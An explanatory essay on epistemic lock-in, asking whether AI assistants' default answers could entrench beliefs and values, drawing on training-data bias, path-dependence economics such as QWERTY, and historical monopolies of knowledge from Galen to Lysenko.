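# Epistemic lock-in: could AI answers freeze beliefs and values?

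## What would it mean for AI to lock in beliefs and values?

Epistemic lock-in is a state in which a society keeps its present beliefs or values because it has become worse at finding and spreading corrections. A handful of AI systems now answer a growing share of the questions that people used to take to books, search engines, teachers and one another. AI mediation means getting facts, explanations and advice through an AI system instead of from the sources themselves. Some researchers worry that AI mediation on a large enough scale could fix the systems' current answers in place, including their errors. Others expect AI to expose errors faster than people did without it.

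### From a question to a default answer

ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, so millions of people have probably asked an AI assistant some version of the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?", though nobody publishes a count. Few of them ask for the answer a Jain or a cattle farmer would give, so most get the default answer, which is the one the model gives when the user hasn't asked for a particular viewpoint. On meat, the default answer tends to list considerations (animal suffering, health, climate, custom) and leave the choice to the user.

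That answer starts with training data. A language model learns to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text. It picks up what people write about meat, in roughly the proportions in which they write it, but the text doesn't represent humanity as a whole. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes how some voices are lost because people feel unwelcome online, because their pages attract few links, or because developers filter those pages out. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The developers of another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", most of them to do with sex. That probably removed a lot of pornography, but also some of what gay and transgender people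 write about themselves. These datasets are old, and developers may well filter more carefully now, but they still have to decide what to keep. A model has also seen little or nothing written after a date known as its knowledge cutoff.

In the next stage, post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves and which answers it prefers. Typically, people (or other models following written rules) compare candidate answers, and further training makes the model favour the kind they chose. The raw text contains many angry arguments for and against eating meat, so the default answer's even tone comes largely from this stage. So does the assistant's treatment of meat as a question on which reasonable people differ, when it will say flatly that slavery is wrong. The data alone don't determine which moral questions the assistant treats as open, so the developer decides or leaves the decision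 to the raters.

Developers can also change a model's answers through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Adding one line that tells the model not to take sides on moral controversies could change the meat answer for everybody the same afternoon, without retraining.

Last, many assistants use retrieval, which means they look up documents when asked a question and base the answer on them. For a question about meat, they might find a government's dietary guideline or a study from last month. Retrieval can supply information from after the model's knowledge cutoff, but only if the search finds it and the model gives it weight against what it learned in training.

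An answer like this could lock in several different things, and people who talk about lock-in don't always say which they mean. One is current opinion, the balance of views in the text of a particular period. A model trained on what was in print in 1750 might well have given a calm, balanced answer about slavery. Another is an official narrative, the version of events that a government or other authority backs. On meat, this is little more than the dietary guideline, but on a massacre or a disputed border it could be the whole answer. It can get in through censored data, legal pressure on the developer, or a search that returns only approved pages. A third is the developer's values, which enter mainly through post-training and the system prompt, and which may agree with neither the public nor the state. The distinction matters in practice because newer data might fix an outdated opinion but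 wouldn't change an answer the developer wants to keep.

### Stable beliefs and locked-in beliefs

Lock-in is a state in which a belief, value or practice has become dominant and is unlikely to be replaced, regardless of its merits. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in much the same way, and gives the belief that the sun goes round the earth as an example of one a population can converge on.

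Epistemic lock-in means that a belief persists because the processes that would normally correct it have weakened. Suppose that most people get their dietary advice from AI assistants, that the assistants all repeat the same guideline, and that the journals that would have published a trial contradicting it have lost their readers and funding. The guideline could then persist for decades after the evidence stopped supporting it, without anybody defending it.

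Value lock-in is a point after which the values of those in power are very unlikely to leave a narrow range. No revolution or foreign shock could end a true case. The famous historical cases are only approximations, because they ended. Confucianism, for example, supplied the official values of successive Chinese dynasties, with interruptions, from the second century BC, when the state adopted it, until the early twentieth century.

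Lock-in also varies in how hard it is to escape. In soft lock-in, people could still get out, but they rarely encounter the alternatives, or they find them difficult to adopt. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, since anyone can buy a different layout but hardly anyone does. It also illustrates path dependence, in which an outcome depends on early and sometimes accidental events as well as the merits of the options. In hard lock-in, people who want change can no longer bring it about because the means of change are gone or blocked. An example would be a state that runs the only AI assistant, has destroyed the older books and jails anyone who teaches from memory.

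None of these definitions makes persistence bad in itself. The germ theory of disease has dominated medicine for well over a century, and assistants shouldn't treat it as an open question. It has lasted because it keeps surviving tests. Fewer patients die when surgeons sterilise their instruments, and when doctors look for the pathogen behind a new epidemic, they find one. Researchers have also amended the theory, for instance when they found that misfolded proteins, which carry no genes, can transmit disease. A dominant belief is merely stable, rather than locked in, if people would notice the evidence turning against it and change their minds.

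Lock-in is hard to observe because it depends on what would happen in a situation that hasn't arisen. Two societies could hold the germ theory with equal confidence even if only one of them were able to drop it, and an opinion poll would find no difference between them. A fall in the diversity of opinion can't prove lock-in by itself either, because opinions also become less diverse when people converge on the truth.

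An argument in Hila's *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests how a stable belief could become locked in without changing. A person can have grounds for a belief by understanding the reasons for it or by getting it from a source that is usually right. Hila argues that language models provide only the second kind of grounds, because they pass on information that other people have already justified. As the models become more reliable, people have less incentive to understand the reasons, and a population could end up holding true beliefs that it doesn't know how to check.

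This argument is philosophical and doesn't rest on measurement. An obvious reply is that most people have always taken germ theory on trust. A fairly small community kept the theory reliable by continuing to test it, and the public's ignorance did no great harm as long as that community existed and could get a hearing. That seems right as far as it goes, but researchers use AI assistants too, so the worry also applies to them.

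### Where the idea comes from

One strand comes from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2005 about a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord divided lasting dystopias into those that nobody wants but people can't coordinate to leave, those that a few people force on the rest, and those that people want because they are mistaken about what is good. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has a chapter on single value systems that take over and persist for an extremely long time. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, counts any property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Much of this writing is about someone gaining power and then using advanced AI to keep it. Epistemic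 lock-in is closest to Ord's third kind of dystopia, which doesn't require anyone to use force.

An older strand of this idea comes from the study of technology. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) use "lock-in" broadly, for the way that built things carry values, though people sometimes cite the paper as a source for the narrower worry about language models. One of their examples is Robert Moses's low bridges around New York, which kept buses from poorer neighbourhoods away from the better public spaces, according to Langdon Winner's well-known but disputed 1980 account. The other is Haussmann's wide Paris boulevards, which made it easier to move troops and harder to protest. They think AI systems can carry a much richer set of values than a bridge can, and they urge designers to think about this early, before path dependence sets in. In a footnote, they also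 ask what designers should do when society as a whole is in moral error, which may be the hardest problem in the subject. Their main remedy for designers imposing their own views is to ask the public what it values, but that doesn't obviously help in this case.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues applied the idea to language models the same year, using the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on these models may entrench older, less inclusive views. They argue that social movements change the language people use to describe events, and the written record changes with it. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and wrote and updated articles on earlier cases. A model trained before these changes would have learned from the earlier record. A movement that the press ignored might never appear in the training data.

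They added that retraining costs so much that even large companies probably couldn't do it often enough to keep up. That claim has not held up well, since developers now release new models several times a year (though you can't tell from a version number how much new text went into the training). Their other point has held up better, because someone still has to choose data that capture the new views and then check that the model has learned them. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of "queer", a slur that the people it targeted reclaimed. A model that had fixed the word's meaning while it was still a slur would have made that harder.

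These early accounts left out how people react to the answers and whether those reactions influence the next AI model. Qiu and colleagues have since formulated this feedback loop as a hypothesis, with a mathematical model.

### How many people ask

In 2021 hardly anyone outside the field talked to a language model. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million that October, and 1.2 billion in September and October 2026, according to OpenAI disclosures collected by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). At a briefing on 2 December, OpenAI again put the figure at more than 1.2 billion and said that over 100 million people now pay, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Those subscribers can also use "dots", agents that monitor a person's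 email and calendar and flag changes without a prompt. This extends AI's role from answering questions to choosing what a person notices.

Sources differ on how concentrated AI use is. When OpenAI still reported 900 million weekly users, it claimed six times the monthly visits and sessions of the next largest AI app, and four times the total time spent on all the others. But TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* lists a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and, as of autumn 2025, more than a billion for Meta AI. Monthly counts run higher than weekly ones, so these totals aren't comparable with OpenAI's, and OpenAI had an incentive to choose flattering measures. AI use seems to be concentrated in a few systems, but these figures don't establish that it is concentrated in one.

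Web search is moving the same way. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI features with the strongest annual growth in search queries in five years. Pichai also says that queries in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search, are about three times as long as traditional ones. People seem to be typing whole questions and expecting an answer, and enough of them do it to affect Google's revenue growth. Southern (2026) notes in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that growth in search revenue slowed for the second quarter in a row, and that AI Mode's lower earnings were one of the reasons given.

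All of these figures come from companies, and they count visits, so a weekly user who wants the causes of the First World War counts the same as one who wants a birthday poem. The relevant measure is how often people settle a question of fact or value by asking an AI and look no further. OpenAI's statement that search use in ChatGPT nearly tripled in a year comes a little closer to that.

### What a lock-in claim has to show

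Getting from a billion users to a frozen society takes four links, and each of them could break.

- **The answers lean one way.** Plain inaccuracy isn't enough, because scattered errors would partly cancel out. The default answers on meat, say, have to tilt in the same direction across most of the systems that people use, and go on doing so.
- **People absorb the lean.** Reading an answer is not the same as believing it. Plenty of those who ask about meat made up their minds long ago, or are doing homework.
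- **Rival sources weaken.** Nobody has to ban the newspaper, the specialist journal or the argumentative uncle. They only have to lose their audience or their income. Google's growing query numbers can't settle this either way, since a query that ends at an AI answer may never send a reader to the page behind it.
- **Correction fails.** Somebody finds the mistake, and the finding reaches neither the answers nor the public.

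With only the first two links in place, AI is something like a very influential newspaper, a familiar problem that societies have generally survived. Adding the third lets soft lock-in begin. The fourth is the hardest to defend, because correction looks technically easy. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, and a retrieval system can pick up a new study the week it appears. Anyone who predicts lock-in must therefore explain why the people able to correct an answer wouldn't do so, whether because they don't know about the error, prefer the answer as it stands, or are forbidden to change it.

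If each of the four links had an even chance and they were independent, the whole chain would have about a 6% chance. But they almost certainly aren't independent, because people who have stopped reading anything else are also the least likely to notice that an answer needs correcting. If the third link holds, the fourth becomes much more likely.

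## How can an AI's default values become hard to replace?

People can voluntarily keep using something that suits them badly if it became more useful each time someone else adopted it. In the 1980s, economists worked out how this happens, mostly with machines in mind. The argument that AI values could lock in relies on their work, so it matters whether the conditions they described hold for AI assistants.

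### Two technologies and a queue

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagined people arriving one at a time to choose between two technologies, A and B. Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates the model with numbers. When nobody has adopted either technology, some people get a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the rest get the reverse. Each person who adopts a technology raises its benefit to later adopters by 0.1, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or because owning what other people own is useful.

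Suppose *a* people have adopted A and *b* people have adopted B. Someone who prefers A gets 10 + 0.1*a* from A and 8 + 0.1*b* from B, so they do better with B when 0.1(*b* − *a*) is more than 2, which means B leads by more than 20 adopters. From then on everybody chooses B, even people who prefer A, and each new adopter increases the lead. Likewise, everybody chooses A once it leads by more than 20.

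Which technology wins depends on who chooses first, even when the people and their preferences stay the same. Suppose 21 people prefer A and 21 prefer B. If those who prefer B choose first, the next person, who prefers A, would get 10 from A and 10.1 from B, and so takes B. The other 20 do the same, and B ends up with all 42. If those who prefer A choose first, A gets all 42. If the two groups alternate, each technology gets 21 and either could still win.

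If people arrive in random order and both types are equally common, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one, until one side is 21 ahead. That takes 441 people on average. A technology that gets 10 ahead by luck before then has about a 74% chance of winning.

In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur pointed out that small subsidies stop working after lock-in. When B first gets 21 adopters ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 would still get someone who prefers A to choose it. A hundred adopters later, the subsidy would have to be more than 10.

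Neither outcome is best for everyone in this version, since the two types want different things. But Arthur also described a case in which everyone ends up worse off than if they had all chosen the other option. At the start, everyone gets 10 from A and 4 from B. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt A, and B's rises by 3 for every ten who adopt B. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if they had all chosen B.

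### The typewriter keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that something like this had happened to typewriters. Christopher Sholes rearranged his typewriter's keys to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington's mechanics mostly finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and other mechanisms were removing the jamming problem. One rival keyboard had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

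But when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, it was adapted to Remington's QWERTY layout. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners picked the layout that employers had. Typists couldn't easily relearn, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David called QWERTY "the wrong system". He relied heavily on a wartime US Navy experiment in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard layout from the 1930s supposedly paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and they later criticized the Navy experiment in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak had gained 75% in speed, while eighteen who had more training on QWERTY gained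 28%. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent, was then the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies, and by one account he ran the experiment himself.

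The critics won that argument, though perhaps not the whole case. The ergonomic studies they cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6% at most. The ergonomist Donald Norman puts it at about 10%, according to Puffert, who accepts that switching wouldn't be worth the cost. But he also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing instruction tipped the balance. History may have picked the keyboard without picking a very bad one. (Some don't even grant that much to accident. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.)

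### Three degrees of path dependence

People who talk about path dependence often run together three claims, which Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated in 1995:

- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. If VHS and Betamax, the rival videotape formats of the 1970s, were equally good, it didn't matter which one won.
- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. This would be true of VHS if Betamax had later developed advantages that its first buyers couldn't foresee.
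- **Third-degree:** people know, or could find out, that a better option is available and worth the cost of getting it, and they still don't get it. The error is remediable, but it persists.

They think remediable errors are rare, because somebody can usually make money by fixing one. In Arthur's example, the owner of technology B could sell it cheaply to the first adopters and recover the loss from later ones. A remediable error lasts only if somebody knows enough to see the better option and yet fails to profit from it. An experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan supports this view. Hossain and Morgan looked for cases in which people in a laboratory market stayed with an inferior product and found none, according to the summary in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

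Britain's coal wagons are probably the best counterexample. According to the research that Puffert reviews, replacing the small, old wagons with larger modern ones would have saved the railways about 56% of their operating costs, but the small wagons stayed in use until after the Second World War. The collieries owned many of them, and the law made the railways either carry them or pay compensation. The railways also wouldn't have saved much until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced only after the government had nationalised both coal and the railways. Puffert isn't sure that even this error was remediable, because nobody has worked out whether changing the law earlier would have been worth the trouble.

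### What could hold an assistant's values in place

People probably choose an assistant mainly for reasons unrelated to its values, such as that it writes good code or came with their phone. They get its default answer on the ethics of eating meat along with everything else, much as people who bought Remington typewriters got the QWERTY layout. A developer's values can therefore reach a billion people without persuading any of them. If the product has increasing returns, so that it becomes more attractive as more people use it, its default values also become harder to replace.

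User data may help make an AI's default values hard to replace. Conversations and ratings help a developer improve its next model, which attracts more users, who supply more data. The gains presumably shrink as data accumulates, and a developer with few users can pay people to rate answers. But user data might still entrench values after it stops improving quality, because people who dislike an assistant's outlook may leave, and the ratings then come increasingly from people who don't mind it.

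Switching costs can also keep a customer with one model, though unlike increasing returns, they don't make the product better for anyone else. A company that has integrated one model into its customer service would have to test its prompts again with another. An assistant with two years of information about someone's work, health and family has an advantage over a more capable one without it. The usual condition, as Cosma Shalizi gives it in his notebook page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, is that people have no reason to switch unless the gain from the new technology, discounted over time, exceeds the cost of switching. Few people would pay much for a slightly different default answer about eating meat, so even a small switching cost could keep them with a model whose values they mildly disagree with.

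Schools and governments choose AI assistants for people who have no say in the decision. In February 2025, California State University announced that it would provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students. That August, OpenAI offered US federal agencies the business version of ChatGPT for a dollar per agency for the first year, and Anthropic and Google made similar offers. These deals look like the subsidies to early adopters that Liebowitz and Margolis described, but there's no reason to expect the developer with the better values to win the bidding. The students are in a similar position to typists in 1890, though they would have less to relearn if they switched, since plain English works on every assistant.

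Copying between developers is probably more important for values than any of this. In distillation, a developer trains one model on answers that another model produced. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released smaller models in January 2025 that it had made by training versions of Meta's and Alibaba's models on the output of its own R1. The aim is usually to pass on skill, but answers also carry tone and judgement, and the new model will pick up some of that unless the developer filters it out. A company could lose all its customers and still have its values survive in its rivals' products. (How alike rival assistants' answers actually are is a separate question.)

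Shared evaluation standards could have a similar effect. If the tests on which developers compete give full marks for listing considerations on both sides, a model that says plainly that factory farming is wrong will lose marks, and its developer has a reason to train it not to say so. These standards have increasing returns, because a test becomes more useful for comparison as more developers report scores on it. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended path dependence from machines to conventions and institutions on related grounds. He argued that people coordinate by forming matching expectations, and he likened the codes that organisations use to communicate to very durable equipment.

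In Arthur's model, one technology should eventually take the whole market if returns keep rising steadily. That hasn't happened yet with AI assistants. ChatGPT's rapid growth is consistent with increasing returns, but also with a good product in a growing market, and Google's Gemini app and Meta AI have grown very large alongside it. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if returns level off, which may be happening here. Google and Meta could also put an assistant in front of audiences they already had. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it, so most could leave without cancelling a subscription. But we can't tell from user totals how many people have switched, or whether values influenced their choice.

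### Where the comparison with keyboards fails

A developer can change an AI assistant's default answer for all its users overnight, whereas replacing QWERTY would have required millions of typists to retrain. AI assistants therefore don't fit Arthur's assumption that each person chooses once, keeps the choice for good, and gets a design that never changes afterward.

Users can resist the replacement of a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought the older model back for paying customers within days. They seem to have missed its manner more than its ethics, and OpenAI could have refused to restore it.

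So loyalty to a product locks in the supplier but not necessarily the product's values, which the supplier can keep for years or change overnight. The coal wagons are a better comparison than the keyboard because the railways that would have gained from replacing them didn't control them. Users don't control a default answer either, so it could remain after most of them stop agreeing with it if the developer has no commercial reason to change it.

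People can also use several assistants. Asking a second one takes a minute and is often free, so it is hard for one product to exclude the others. But this probably does less to help replace a default value, because people only check an answer if they already doubt it, and the second assistant may have been trained on the first one's output.

The biggest difference between values and technical standards such as keyboard layouts is that people argue about values. Dvorak enthusiasts think QWERTY wastes typists' time, but many vegans think eating meat is wrong, and they will say so in person, in print and to the company that trains the model. It also isn't obvious that moral views have increasing returns. A rule of politeness works better when everyone follows it, but the claim that pigs suffer doesn't become better supported because more people believe it. A view does become more comfortable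 to hold as it spreads, which is a kind of increasing return, but dissenters have often been willing to hold unpopular views anyway.

The market remedy for lock-in looks weak for values. Nobody owns the view that eating meat is wrong, so nobody can subsidise its first adherents and recoup the money from later ones. Campaigners spend money and years on such causes without expecting a profit. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their scepticism about lock-in to private markets and add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

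The three degrees are also harder to apply to values. Timing typists can show which keyboard layout is faster, but no similar test shows which moral default is worse, so people will disagree about whether there is an error to remedy. If nobody could yet know that a default is wrong, Liebowitz and Margolis would class it as second-degree and say that it isn't inefficient in any meaningful sense. They take the state of knowledge as given, which is reasonable for keyboards because using QWERTY doesn't stop anyone from testing another layout. But people consult an assistant while they are making up their minds, so its default answer could affect whether they ever discover the error.

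## How did earlier monopolies of knowledge last, and what ended them?

A typist who switched to the Dvorak keyboard risked a few weeks of slow typing, but a physician, printer or biologist who departed from an enforced doctrine could lose much more. Its enforcers also often controlled the means of publishing alternatives. The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis called this kind of control a monopoly of knowledge. In *Empire and Communications* and *The Bias of Communication*, both published around 1950, he argued that whoever controls a society's main medium, and the skills needed to use it, largely decides what counts as known.

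In ancient Egypt, the monarchy and its scribes recorded sacred knowledge in hieroglyphs on stone. Papyrus was lighter and cheaper, and Innis linked its spread to a decline in royal authority after about 2540 BC. According to media-studies.ca's summary, he saw a similar pattern in medieval Europe, where everyday languages written on paper challenged the Church's Latin on parchment. His evidence is mostly that the changes in medium and authority happened at about the same time. His theory also leaves out people who have access to the medium but are afraid to use it. In the cases below, control of jobs, examinations and courts mattered at least as much as control of the medium.

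### Galen's anatomy

Galen of Pergamon, a Greek physician who died in the early third century, couldn't dissect human corpses, so he dissected monkeys, pigs and oxen and attributed some of what he found to people. He described a network of fine vessels at the base of the human brain, though oxen have this network and humans don't. He also thought blood seeped from one side of the heart to the other through invisible pores.

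No single authority enforced Galen's views. Medical faculties taught them and examined students on them, and the bodies that licensed physicians sometimes defended them. In 1559 the London College of Physicians made John Geynes, who had said Galen made mistakes, sign a retraction before admitting him. But teachers could usually explain away contrary evidence without punishing anybody. When dissections of human bodies didn't match Galen's descriptions, the Paris anatomist Jacobus Sylvius suggested that the human body had changed since Galen's day.

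Galen's anatomy lasted about 1,300 years. He claimed that blood passed through pores in the wall between the heart's ventricles. Ibn al-Nafis, a physician in thirteenth-century Cairo, denied that these pores existed and described how blood passes through the lungs, but this seems to have had little influence on European teaching. In 1543 Andreas Vesalius, who taught at Padua and dissected human bodies, published a large illustrated anatomy in Basel. Readers elsewhere could compare his woodcuts with a corpse. Vesalius had learned partly from Galen's manual of dissection, which scholars had recently recovered and printed, and in which Galen urges readers to look for themselves.

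William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps out more blood in half an hour than the body contains, even if each beat moves only half an ounce. Galen had taught that the liver makes blood from food, but it couldn't make that much, so the blood had to circulate. The Paris medical faculty resisted this for decades, and in the early 1670s Louis XIV bypassed the faculty by having an anatomist teach circulation at the royal garden. Treatment changed more slowly than anatomy. Physicians went on bleeding patients into the nineteenth century, since many recovered anyway and nobody was systematically comparing them with patients who hadn't been bled.

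### Printing and the Index

After the 1450s, printers could produce books much faster than scribes, but what they printed depended on how many of them were competing. Using data on printing in European cities from 1454 to 1600, Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, found that competition among a city's printers predicted the content of its books, and that cities that printed more Protestant books saw more institutional change during the Reformation. A city that already leaned Protestant could have attracted printers to make Protestant books, so they also used printers' deaths, which changed competition for reasons unrelated to what readers wanted, and the relationships held.

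*New media, competition and growth* covers more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities. When an owner-manager died prematurely, the firm's output fell sharply, but new firms entered the market, and the city's total output rose and stayed higher. This suggests qualifying Innis's argument, since a cheap medium probably does less to break a monopoly of knowledge if one firm controls the presses.

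The Catholic Church and Catholic rulers responded with lists of forbidden books. The University of Paris issued the first formal index in 1544, and Pope Paul IV issued a Roman one in 1559 that condemned about 1,000 writings. He banned more than half of these because their authors had left the faith, though the writings contained nothing against religion. In Venice, officials inspected the customs house and the bookshops, fined booksellers and burned their stock. Punishments for authors ranged from forced recantation to death, but many authors and printers went unpunished.

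Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, measured how well the sixteenth-century indexes kept banned authors out of print. They matched the 2,118 listed authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions. For each index, they compared how often printers within 500 kilometres published banned and unbanned authors before and after it appeared, allowing for lasting differences between authors and between cities. Before the Paris index, a banned author had a 2.3% chance of appearing in print in a given city in a given decade. The index reduced that by 1.5 percentage points, or about two thirds.

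The reduction was larger in France (2.1 points) than outside it (1.3). Older accounts describe the trade in forbidden books moving from Paris to Lyon and Holland. The Roman index had no measurable effect on the printing of Protestant authors, but it reduced the printing of other banned writers. By 1559 the Church was probably too late to stop the Protestants, though it could still discourage dissenters within its own ranks.

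Becker and colleagues also found that cities that printed more forbidden authors attracted more prominent people and grew faster. The books may not have caused this, since a tolerant city could attract both printers and thinkers. Similarly, *Nepotism vs. intergenerational transmission of human capital in Academia (1088–1800)* reports that 49.8% of scholars at Catholic institutions had published nothing, against 13.3% at Protestant ones. The study links the difference partly to how often professors' sons inherited their fathers' posts, so censorship may not explain all of it.

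The Index formally lasted until 1966, by which time Catholic governments had mostly stopped enforcing it. The Church had removed works by Copernicus and Galileo from it by 1835, long after astronomers had stopped needing the Church's permission.

### What the Spanish Inquisition left behind

Spain barely needed an index, since printers there had hardly ever published the leading Protestant authors because the Inquisition had been prosecuting heresy since 1478. The Inquisition relied on secret denunciations, usually followed by testimony from the accused person's relatives and acquaintances. More than a quarter of its trials in the mid-sixteenth century were for "heretical propositions", which included things people had said aloud. It held an estimated 136,000 trials, or about 380 a year across Spain, so most people never faced one, but tribunals announced sentences at large public ceremonies,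 and neighbours remembered them.

Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021), in *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, used 67,521 trial records to study whether the effects of the Spanish Inquisition outlasted it. For each municipality, they calculated the share of years with surviving records in which the Inquisition tried at least one resident, and compared this with present-day surveys of trust, education levels, and incomes estimated from brightness at night. Median income per person was €19,450 in places with no recorded trials and under €18,000 where the Inquisition was active in more than three years out of four. Trust and education were also lower in heavily persecuted places. They estimate that Spain's national production would be 4.1% higher today if the Inquisition had never existed.

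I give more weight to the direction of this result than to the 4.1%. The differences persist after controls for earlier wealth and religiosity, so the Inquisition probably didn't just pick towns that were already poor or devout. But about half of all municipalities have no recorded trials, and some of those may have had trials whose records were lost. Official income estimates based on tax returns cover 36% of municipalities and give a less precise result. Even so, the study suggests that when censors damage the habits people need to correct errors, such as speaking frankly to neighbours, the damage could last for generations after the censors have gone. Liberal ideas had weakened the Inquisition by the late eighteenth century, and the Spanish state dissolved it in 1834.

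### The Qing inquisitions and the examination canon

China's Qing emperors, Manchus who took Beijing in 1644, exercised control through the civil service examination and the literary inquisition. From the early fourteenth century, examination candidates had to follow the philosopher Zhu Xi's interpretation of the Confucian classics, so most ambitious men spent their youth learning the same canon. In the literary inquisition, officials investigated people for what they had written. Private woodblock printing was cheap and common, so the emperors relied on making authors afraid rather than on owning the presses.

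In the 1770s Wang Xihou, a dictionary maker in his sixties, offended the Qianlong emperor by criticising a dictionary that the emperor's grandfather had commissioned. The provincial governor had found nothing wrong with Wang's book. The emperor had Wang executed, enslaved 21 members of his family and nearly executed the governor too, according to *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital* (Xue and Koyama, 2019). The rules were so vague that no writer could be sure of staying within them.

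Xue and Koyama studied 86 such cases between 1661 and 1788. They compared prefectures (districts below the level of a province) before and after their first case with similar prefectures that had not yet had one. The number of local charities, which they use to measure people's willingness to cooperate, fell by 38% on average relative to the others. The gap widened for four decades and lasted into the early twentieth century. The emperor's whims decided many cases, which makes it less likely that the affected prefectures were already in decline.

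An earlier working paper, *The Literary Inquisition* (Koyama and Xue 2015), estimated that a province produced about 3.5 fewer officials per decade through the examinations after an inquisition, though the figure ranged from 1.8 to 4.4 depending on the method. One historian doubted that fear had silenced scholars, noting that a leading intellectual had approved of the inquisitions. Koyama and Xue reply that such approval is itself a sign of repression. That may be true, but if both silence and praise count as signs of fear, the writings of the period can't show whether scholars were afraid. The charity figures are more useful because people didn't found charities to please the censor.

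The inquisitions ended when weaker emperors succeeded Qianlong. The examination canon lasted until 1905, when the court abolished the examinations after defeats by Britain, Japan and the foreign armies that occupied Beijing in 1900. Some banned books survived. In 1774 officials punished two distant relatives of the Ming loyalist Qu Dajun, a half-literate peddler and another who couldn't read at all, for keeping his works. An eyewitness account of the Manchu massacre at Yangzhou in 1645 survived in Japan, and revolutionaries reprinted it around 1900 to turn readers against the dynasty.

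### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on traits they acquired from their environment. He promised to improve harvests quickly, and Stalin supported him. Lysenko became head of the Soviet agricultural academy in 1938. Two years later the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, who died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had approved his views. Officials then dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and withdrew textbooks.

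Lysenko's methods failed visibly. He had foresters plant trees in dense clusters, for instance, on the theory that members of a species don't compete with one another, and most of the trees died. But a bad harvest has many possible causes, and critics who blamed Lysenko risked their careers. He kept his influence after Stalin died in 1953 because Nikita Khrushchev also came to support him. Lysenko fell only after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, about thirty years after Lysenko's rise and sixteen after the ban on genetics.

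Soviet biology recovered fairly quickly because genetics had continued elsewhere. Western researchers had kept working and publishing, and some Soviet physicists, whom the state needed for its weapons, had sheltered geneticists in their institutes. The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote a history of the affair that circulated in typescript before an American publisher printed it in 1969.

### Mokyr on fragmented Europe

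The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe's political divisions protected people with new ideas. A ruler could ban a book or expel its author, but a neighbouring ruler might welcome both, for profit, for prestige or to annoy a rival. Descartes did much of his work in the Dutch Republic, and Locke stayed there until the political climate in England changed. Galileo was under house arrest near Florence, but his last great book was published in Leiden in 1638. Rulers who knew that suppression would fail had less reason to try it. A Chinese scholar who offended the emperor had no comparable neighbouring state to flee to.

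Mokyr doesn't think political fragmentation alone was enough. Europe's scholars also shared Latin and a network of correspondence, so an idea that survived in one state could reach readers in all of them. This makes the argument more plausible but harder to test, since few other places have combined political division with so much intellectual exchange.

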